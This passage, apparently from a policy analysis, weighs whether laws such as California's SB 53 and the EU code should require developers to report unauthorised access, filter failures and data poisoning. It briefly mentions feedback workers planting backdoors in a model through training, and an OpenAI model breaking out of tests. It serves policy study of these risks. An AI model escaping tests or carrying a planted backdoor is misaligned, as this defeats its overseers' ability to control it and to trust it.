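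Under the EU code, a signatory must update its Model Report if it has good reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds. A filter being off for eleven months could be such a reason, particularly since Anthropic later raised its own risk rating. The AI Office would then learn about the failure even though it wasn't a serious incident.

It is also unclear whether SB 53 covers data poisoning by feedback workers. The law applies to "unauthorized" modification of a model's weights, but a worker who plants a backdoor changes the weights through the developer's own training process. A court would have to decide whether permission to give honest feedback extends to dishonest feedback. The developer would have to report the poisoning only if it resulted in death or bodily injury.

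### Whether developers should have to report unauthorised access

The main argument for covering access is that a person can use a model to help with a cyberattack without having its weights. Stolen weights pose a more lasting danger, which is a reason for stricter rules on theft but not for ignoring access.

Reports of harmless failures could also prevent harmful ones. GovAI points out that the public learned about recent incidents through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, victims and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already required reporting. Anthropic disclosed the filter gap at least 106 days after closing it. With earlier notice, other developers could have used that time to check their own feedback platforms. A regulator that knew about a fault at a shared vendor could have warned the vendor's other clients without naming the company that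 reported it.

One argument against wider reporting duties is that officials might receive so many reports that they miss the few that matter. If every unauthorised use of a model were a reportable incident, the fraudulent accounts that Anthropic linked to distillation could alone have produced thousands of reports about models already on sale.

A reporting duty can also discourage companies from looking for problems. Anthropic chose to search its old transcripts, but a developer that expected each discovery to lead to a lawsuit might search less carefully. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, but the attorney general can still sue a developer for violating its framework, and a report could supply the evidence. Reports also describe weaknesses that attackers could use if the regulator's systems leaked.

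Industry groups also object to separate state rules. According to Xinhua, the Business Software Alliance opposed California's auditing laws because they would add to regulatory fragmentation while national and international standards were still developing. The same objection applies to incident reporting, since a developer might have to report one incident to three authorities, each with its own definition and deadline. SB 53 partly addresses this by letting the state accept equivalent federal reporting rules in place of its own.

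A narrow reporting duty would avoid much of the volume problem. The law could require developers to report unauthorised use only of models they had withheld for safety reasons, and filter failures only when they lasted more than a few days. This would cover both Anthropic cases but not an ordinary stolen customer account. To keep companies looking for faults, lawmakers could reduce the penalty for those that report promptly.

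State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued by the governor in September, asked officials for advice on expanding the definition of a critical safety incident to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The expanded definition would probably cover models that break out of tests, as OpenAI's did, but neither of the Anthropic cases involved a model escaping control.

*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarised the resulting recommendations in November. They include wider incident reporting and independent safety testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. Testing during training could subject feedback platforms to outside scrutiny while workers are still using unfinished models. Developers would not have to follow the recommendations unless the legislature wrote them into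 law.
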